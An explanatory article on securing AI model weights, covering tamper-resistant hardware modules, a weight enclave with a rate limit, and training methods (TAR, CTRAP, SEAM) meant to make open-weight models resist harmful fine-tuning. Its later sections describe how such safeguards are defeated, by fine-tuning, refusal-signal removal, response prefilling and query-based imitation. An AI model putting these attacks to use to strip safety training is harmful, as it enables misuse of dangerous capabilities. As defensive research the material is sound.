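Gekker and colleagues, mostly from the security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND, propose a stricter design. Their secure weight module would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant boundary. It would have no operating system and accept only a few commands, mainly to run the model. A TEE depends on dozens of components, any one of which can expose the weights if it fails. The module would be a single device, simple enough that engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it is secure. More than 20 experts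 from industry, government and elsewhere helped rank the field's priorities by importance, and confidential computing came fourth and the module eighth.

The proposal calls for sensors, zeroization and defences against electromagnetic and power measurements that go beyond FIPS 140-3, because the standard wasn't explicitly designed for attacks by states. It also calls for a weight store that the chip can write only once, which would stop an intruder from tampering with the model. This would also prevent the chip from overwriting the weights in an emergency, so the designers would have to give the erasing circuit separate write access to the store, or use memory that loses its contents quickly without power.

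Even a module with a perfect enclosure has to answer requests, which is the weakness Clayton and Bond exploited in IBM's card. An attacker who collects enough answers can use them to build an imitation of the model. HSM makers had decades of research on which commands are safe to allow, but Gekker and colleagues say no equivalent exists for running AI models. They suggest returning less detail with each answer, adding a little random noise, and watching for suspicious patterns of requests.

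Thiergart and colleagues take a different approach to theft over a network. Their standard aims at Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 RAND report for protection that could plausibly stop the most capable states. They assume an attacker with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The machines that hold the weights would sit in a "weight enclave" whose outgoing connection has a hardware speed limit. The limit lengthens t_save rather than speeding up the erasure. At one megabyte a second, an example rather than a figure from the standard, a terabyte would take more than 11 days to leave, even if nobody noticed. Text answers are small enough to still get through. The limit doesn't slow down a thief in the room with the accelerator, so the standard also requires tamper protection, and the response to tampering may include zeroization.

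This hardware takes years to build. Gekker and colleagues cite industry estimates of 18 months to four years for tamper resistance that could withstand attacks by a state, and in July 2026 they thought the complete module was probably several years from production. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard, wants AI labs to be able to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that adding new security hardware to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for leading AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. A lab that only needs to equip one weight enclave could avoid waiting for the older chips to become outdated, but it would still have to persuade a chip manufacturer to start designing the hardware now.

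## Models trained to lose a capability when someone alters them

Protected hardware helps only a developer who keeps the weights private. Many developers publish their weights, and anyone can then copy, run and alter these open-weight models on their own computers. The main safeguard in such a model is usually a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, which the developer adds late in training. A user can remove this tendency by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on new data. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites a test in which ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Many users lack the skill or motive to remove them, but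 highly motivated attackers are a concern.

Some researchers have therefore tried to build a response to tampering into the weights. A self-destructing model is trained so that fine-tuning it for a forbidden use either fails or ruins its general ability.

### Rehearsing the attack during training

Training lowers a model's loss, a number that measures how badly it does on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest, and each training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. An attacker who fine-tunes a published model uses the same process with harmful examples. The developer can simulate this attack before release and adjust the weights until the attack fails.

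Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, introduced the idea. Each round of their training has two loops:

1. The inner loop copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on the forbidden task for a few steps, as an attacker would.
2. The outer loop measures how well the altered copy does the forbidden task and changes the original weights so that the next copy will do worse. It also trains the original on a task the developer wants to keep, because otherwise the easiest way to fail at one task would be to fail at everything.

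Write θ for the model's weights and θ_k for the weights after *k* steps of the simulated attack. If the inner loop runs for *K* steps, the outer loop minimises

L_wanted(θ) − (1/*K*) · [L_forbidden(θ_1) + … + L_forbidden(θ_*K*)].

The minus sign makes the outer loop increase the forbidden loss that the attacker would have after fine-tuning. Ordinary safety training covers only how the model behaves before anyone alters it.

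Henderson and colleagues tested this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies. They wanted the model to recognise a person's profession but not their gender. Recognising gender stood in for a government's use of AI to pick out minorities. An attacker who could try 50 combinations of settings and train for up to 1,000 steps did no better than someone who started from random weights, however many examples the attacker had. The defence needed to simulate only 16 steps of the attacker's training. When the team left out this simulation, called the inner loop, the defence had no visible effect.

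They also had to keep the model from giving the wrong answer every time. This is the simplest way to raise the loss on a yes-or-no question, but an attacker can then reverse every answer and be right. The team therefore let the simulated attacker rescale the model's outputs before they measured the loss, so that reliably wrong answers no longer raised it.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the same scheme to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion weights. Their method, TAR, first suppresses the model's knowledge of one dangerous field and then trains it for 750 rounds against simulated attacks of 64 steps each. It minimises

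λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and E averages over attacks with different data. L_TR is low when the attack has failed. L_retain is low when the model still does well on harmless text and its internal activity on that text has barely changed. The two λs weight the two goals.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When the team maximised the attacker's loss, as Henderson and colleagues had done, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply for the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. TAR instead rewards the attacked model for spreading its predictions evenly over the possible next words, which eventually held the simulated attacker back for all 64 steps.

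The team then ran up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, usually for 500 steps each, and tested the models with multiple-choice questions. These are the results for biosecurity.

| Version of the model | Biosecurity, before the attacks | Biosecurity, average after the attacks | Other subjects, before the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
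| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

RMU seemed to remove most of the knowledge, but after the attacks the model was back to 88% of the unprotected model's lead over random guessing. With TAR it regained only 22%. However, TAR also reduced the model's general ability. Before any attack, the protected model scored 12.6 points lower on other subjects, a loss of almost a third of its lead over guessing. The average loss over the three fields was 10.6 points.

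TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Tamirisa and colleagues also report uneven protection against some kinds of fine-tuning not used in the rehearsals, and they did not train the model to resist manipulation through its inputs.

### Ruining the whole model

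TAR leaves the attacker with a working model that resists one kind of training. In 2025, two groups tried to make harmful training also destroy the model's general ability, which is closer to a hardware module wiping its memory when someone tampers with it.

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, train the model to repeat one meaningless word after a harmful update. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples. One simulated attack step of size α moves the weights to θ − α*g*, and the developer minimises

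L_align(θ) + λ · L_collapse(θ − α*g*).

L_align is the ordinary safety training loss. L_collapse measures how far the altered model is from giving the chosen word a probability of 1 in every context, so a low value means the altered model ignores what the user wrote. The unaltered model works normally because the formula applies L_collapse only to the model one step away.

After fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples, Google's 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 gave harmful results on 65.5% of test questions without protection and 11.3% with CTRAP. Across three models and several attack strengths, CTRAP reduced the average rate of harmful results from 25.1% to 4.0%. The protected models learned harmless tasks about as well as unprotected ones, although the safety training took 2.8 times as long. Yi and colleagues show an example of an attacked model that answers by repeating "error". In one plot, they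 present a rising collapse loss as a sign that the trap has been triggered, but by their own definition the loss should fall as the model collapses.

Wang and colleagues call their method SEAM. It makes the gradients of harmful and harmless training point in opposite directions. Let *g*_h be the gradient on harmful examples and *g*_b the gradient on harmless ones. After one harmful training step of size η, the loss on harmless examples is approximately

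L_b(θ − η*g*_h) ≈ L_b(θ) − η · |*g*_h| · |*g*_b| · cos(*g*_h, *g*_b).

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. If it is negative, every step that teaches the model something harmful also raises its loss on harmless tasks. SEAM therefore minimises

L_ul(θ) + α · L_up(θ) + β · cos(*g*_h, *g*_b).

L_ul pushes the model away from harmful answers, so the attacker needs more training to bring them back, and that training does more damage to the model. L_up trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Without it, the model's general ability fell to near-random levels during SEAM's own training. Minimising the cosine exactly would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so SEAM estimates them from the difference between gradients at two nearby points.

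The team attacked Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, with 1,000 harmful examples over 250 steps. They ran the attack at five strengths, 20 times each. The harmfulness score comes from an automatic classifier, and the general score is the average of four standard tests. Before the attacks, the general score was 51.6 without SEAM and 50.8 with it.

| Attack | Harmfulness, no defence | General score, no defence | Harmfulness, SEAM | General score, SEAM |
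|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 2 | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 3 | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 4 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 5 (strongest) | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The model still refused after the weaker attacks, while the two strongest reduced its output to strings of "to", "the" and punctuation. When the team removed the cosine term from training, attacks no longer affected the general score, so this term causes the collapse.

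Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score is above 10 and its general score is above 30. No attack in their main comparison achieved this, but four results elsewhere in the paper meet both thresholds. One model, whose defensive training covered only half of the categories of harm, was attacked with the other half and scored 11.7 for harmfulness and 49.7 on the general score. Two newer Llama models also met the thresholds, with scores of 17.5 and 40.4 for the one with 3 billion weights and 12.6 and 35.5 for the one with 8 billion. These three models were still much less harmful than unprotected ones. The fourth, a Llama 2 model trained with β at a hundredth of its usual value, scored 67.5 and 47.3. Its harmfulness was not far below the 78.8 measured without any defence, so the trap depends on giving the cosine term enough weight. The choice between a harmless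 model and a useless one therefore isn't quite as strict as the main comparison suggests.

### What other researchers found

The inventors of a defence usually choose the attacks for its first tests. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues present several case studies of safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning and "caution against over-reliance on such methods in their current state". According to *A Few Steps Further* (2026), they found that these defences can be far more brittle than the original evaluations suggested.

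*A Few Steps Further* extends the tests from two defences to six and concludes that such defences erode under continued training. It measures harmfulness and general ability throughout the attacker's training, not just at the end. *TamperTest*, a testing framework, also follows the model through the whole fine-tuning run. Repeated measurement matters because a defence that delays an attacker by 500 training steps looks perfect in a test that stops at step 500.

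Other attacks don't involve fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two of these against TAR and SEAM. One removes the internal signal that makes a model refuse, and the other starts the model's answer with cooperative words. Attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the safeguard and the test. They explain that a large model's original training gives it a lot of harmful knowledge, so an attacker often only has to stop it refusing. The researchers trained the protected models themselves and used different data for SEAM than its inventors had, which may have weakened SEAM.

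But Wang and colleagues had found the same gap. In their test, an attack that removes the refusal signal succeeded 98% of the time against SEAM and 99% of the time against the unprotected model. Further training on more varied refusals cut the success rate to 36%. Kuo and colleagues also propose including such an attack in the rehearsals, which lowered success rates by 10% to 20%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, which tests a self-destructing model among others, argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure for this reason. Someone who runs a model on their own machine can change its prompts or its internal activity much more easily than its weights.

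*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models contain no results from tampering tests. It also finds that safeguards that withstand one kind of tampering can fail against another.

### Four things a hardware module relies on

A self-destructing model has a similar purpose to a tamper-responsive module, but the module's protection depends on four conditions, and a published model meets only one of them, and only partly.

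The attacker can't control a module's erasing circuit, which in IBM's card sits behind a membrane and has its own battery. A published model is a file of numbers, and nothing happens to it until somebody runs a program on it. The attacker ruins a SEAM model himself, by training it on his own computer. He decides which examples to use, how large each step is, which weights may change and when to stop. He can also save a copy every few steps and go back to the last one that still worked.

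Wang and colleagues did test attackers who use some of this freedom by mixing in harmless training to preserve the model's ability, adding noise to the gradients, keeping some layers fixed, or trying to undo the opposition between the gradients. SEAM kept the harmfulness score below 10 in all these tests. But the researchers acknowledge that future work could design attacks to get around the trap, particularly ones that pursue one harmful task while preserving general ability. Hardware designers face similar uncertainty about new drills, but a new drill still has to get through a physical membrane without setting off the alarm.

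A module also needs an event to trigger the erasure, and the trained models partly meet this condition. Their trigger is a training step in a harmful direction. The low-resource methods in Kuo and colleagues' tests involve no such step, so they trigger nothing. Similarly, Clayton and Bond obtained the keys from IBM's card through commands that it allowed, without triggering erasure.

False alarms seem rare by comparison. SEAM models learned mathematics, medicine and law about as well as unprotected ones. Training on questions that sound dangerous but are harmless didn't damage them either. A false alarm would do little harm to an honest user, who could download the model again.

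The third condition is that the attacker can't get another copy of what he destroys. With 20 modules that hold the same key, he gets 20 attempts. With a published model he gets as many as he likes, because he can keep copying the file, and a method that works on one copy works on all of them. Once one attacker succeeds, he can publish the altered weights for everyone else. Keeping the original file from the public isn't dependable either. Henderson and colleagues note that Meta's Llama leaked online although Meta had given it only to people it approved.

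Finally, an erased module can't get its key back, but a typical attacker who ruined a model would reload the original file. At two bytes per weight, Llama 2 takes up 14 gigabytes, which a drive that reads 5 gigabytes a second can load in about three seconds. Repairing the ruined weights is much harder. Wang and colleagues tried to repair a Llama 2 model that their trap had ruined, using 10,000 examples and 50 times as much computation as the original attack. Its general score rose from 24.5 to 25.8 at best, compared with 51.6 before the attack. They conclude that full restoration might cost as much as training the model from scratch, which would put it out of reach of a typical attacker.

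Timing leads to the same conclusion. An attacker has a saved copy of a published model as soon as the download ends, before he has done anything that could trigger a response, so no erasure can be fast enough. Similarly, no program can limit its own use if its holder can copy it.

The comparison works better for CTRAP, because Yi and colleagues designed it for companies that fine-tune models for their customers. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains the model and keeps the weights on its own servers, so the customer can't stop the training just before the collapse or work on a saved copy. He could upload new examples and try again, since the company still has the undamaged original. But he pays a fee for each attempt, and if his model suddenly produces nothing but "error", the company has a reason to look at what he uploaded and close his account. The company could also catch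 some of the same people without a trap by testing every customer's finished model for harmful answers.

### When failure costs only another try

Defenders of these models can accept all of this and reply that a published model needs only tamper resistance. A safe doesn't destroy its contents either, but it is useful because opening it takes time and money. Likewise, they can argue, the defence succeeds if it makes every way of misusing the model too expensive. Henderson and colleagues aimed to raise the cost until an attacker would rather start from scratch than use the published model, and they offered the method as one layer among several.

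Suppose that one attempt at fine-tuning a protected model costs $500 and succeeds 5% of the time. On average the attacker needs 1 / 0.05 = 20 attempts, so he can expect to pay

$500 / 0.05 = $10,000.

The $10,000 cost is a real improvement on 20 cents and enough to deter someone who is merely curious, but the self-destruction adds almost nothing to it. If *c* is the cost of an attempt, *p* the chance of success and *r* the cost of restoring the starting point after a failure, the expected cost is at most (*c* + *r*) / *p*. For a published model, *r* is the cost of reading from a drive for a few seconds. Even if that were one cent, it would add only 20 cents to the $10,000. If a bank's module erases the only copy of a key, the attacker cannot restore it at any price.

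SEAM and TAR can still help by lowering *p* or raising *c*. If a defence cut the attacker's chance of success to 0.05% per attempt, the expected cost would be $1 million, whether or not failed attempts ruined the model. A visible collapse may even help the attacker, who can measure the model's general ability during training, stop as soon as it drops, and save most of the $500.

*Fool's Gold* (2026) instead uses decoys to mislead people who remove a model's refusals. It tests the defence on models from 9 billion to 122 billion weights, while the SEAM and CTRAP experiments went no higher than 9 billion. An attacker can recognise gibberish at once, but checking whether a plausible answer on a dangerous subject is false may take an expert or a laboratory. He can still reload the file, but each attempt takes more work unless he recognises the decoy.

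The reply also depends on the word "every", because an attacker will use the cheapest method that works. If fine-tuning costs $10,000 but removing the refusal signal costs $50, the defence has raised the price of an attack only to $50. Kuo and colleagues expect attackers to try such methods before fine-tuning, because they need so little computation. Only the first success has to be paid for. If someone spends $10,000 and shares the result with a thousand others, it comes to about $10 each. A safe gives better protection, because a burglar who opens one still has to open the next.

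### What it means to destroy a capability

A cryptographic key counts as destroyed when the attacker can't guess the missing bits. Researchers have to define a destroyed capability differently, because a model that has lost one can learn it again. A model that gives only wrong answers about pathogens may have lost the knowledge, or it may need just a few examples to recover it, so the useful measure is how much training the model needs to relearn the capability.

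Henderson and colleagues give two versions, both of which compare the published model with one that starts from random weights. The first fixes the amount of data and measures performance:

E_data = max M(f(θ, D)) − max M(f(θ_r, D)).

D is the attacker's set of examples, f is a method of training, M is the score on the forbidden task, θ_r is a set of random weights, and each maximum is over all the methods the attacker has the resources to try. If E_data is zero or less, the published model gives him no advantage. The second version fixes the score and measures how much computation the published model saves him in reaching it. They tested only the first version.

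The maximum matters in the definition because an attacker who has tried 26 methods keeps the best result, not the average. TAR's 35.2% in biosecurity is an average. Tamirisa and colleagues found that most attacks left the model near random guessing but a few did better, and an attacker with the file would use one of those.

Random weights are a reasonable baseline for a very small model like BERT-tiny, but not for a large one. A large model that knows nothing about pathogens can still read, reason and write, so it will learn microbiology much faster than random weights would, even if nobody ever taught it any. A fairer comparison is with a twin that had the same general training without the dangerous material. If C is the cost of reaching a given level of skill, the measure is

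R = C(treated model) / C(twin that never learned it).

Suppose the twin needs 100 hours of training to reach that level. If the treated model also needs 100, R is 1 and the treatment has destroyed the capability. If the treated model needs only 2, R is 0.02. Starting from its weights still saves 98% of the training time, so the treatment has mostly hidden the capability. An R above 1 would mean that the treatment also made the capability harder to relearn, which is TAR's aim.

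Results so far suggest that R is often low for methods that only remove knowledge. RMU brought biosecurity scores close to guessing, but the attacks restored most of them within a few hundred steps. Yi and colleagues tested two other removal methods, NPO and RepNoise, with 500 harmful examples. Both slowed the attacker at first, but after 400 steps the models were learning harmful answers about as well as an unprotected model. Neither result gives a value for R, because both compare the treated model with an unprotected one instead of an untaught twin. A model that relearns quickly might still contain the knowledge, or it might learn any new material quickly.

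Yi and colleagues favour the second explanation. They argue that a model's general ability to learn lets it relearn harmful behaviour whatever the developer has removed, so they target that ability instead. If they are right, R would stay at 1 and both costs would stay low even after a perfect removal.

### Leaving the knowledge out before training

A developer can deliberately train a version of the model that is never taught the dangerous subject, and publish that version instead. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes removing documents about the subject from the pretraining data, the huge collection of text from which a model first learns, before training begins. It claims that this builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models.

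Filtering avoids the race between the attacker and the erasure. A module that derives its key from its enclosure has nothing to erase while it is switched off, and a filtered model likewise has no dangerous knowledge to destroy. Controlling the training or keeping the original file doesn't help the attacker, because the original lacks the knowledge too. Removing the model's refusals doesn't help him either, if the model has nothing to reveal. Filtering therefore deals with the weakness that Kuo and colleagues identified in safeguards that suppress answers but leave the knowledge in place.

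But the filter has to find the right documents. Suppose a developer has 10 billion documents, of which 0.1% are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous documents and wrongly removes 1% of the rest would leave 500,000 dangerous documents in the training data. It would also discard almost 100 million harmless ones, about ten for every dangerous one it catches. The harmless ones are likely to come from neighbouring subjects such as medicine and microbiology, so the model could lose useful knowledge of those subjects.

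An attacker can also supply the documents the developer left out, either by fine-tuning the filtered model on them or by putting them into its prompt and having it explain them. He has to find them first, which is a small obstacle if they are in a university library but a serious one if they are rare. R is 1 for a filtered model by definition, but this means only that the attacker has to do all the work of teaching it. Tamper resistance depends on how hard that work is, and a model that lacks the knowledge can still learn it quickly. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes this distinction in its title.

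Filtering training data works better for removing knowledge than behaviour. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous pathogens, but can't filter out the ability to write persuasively, which a model learns from ordinary text and which is as useful for fraud as for advertising. Filtering also can't be applied to a model that has already been trained, so the developer has to train a new one from the beginning, and the old version stays in circulation if it was ever public. Henderson and colleagues similarly point out that when access to a model is restricted, malicious users turn to an equally capable one if it is openly available.
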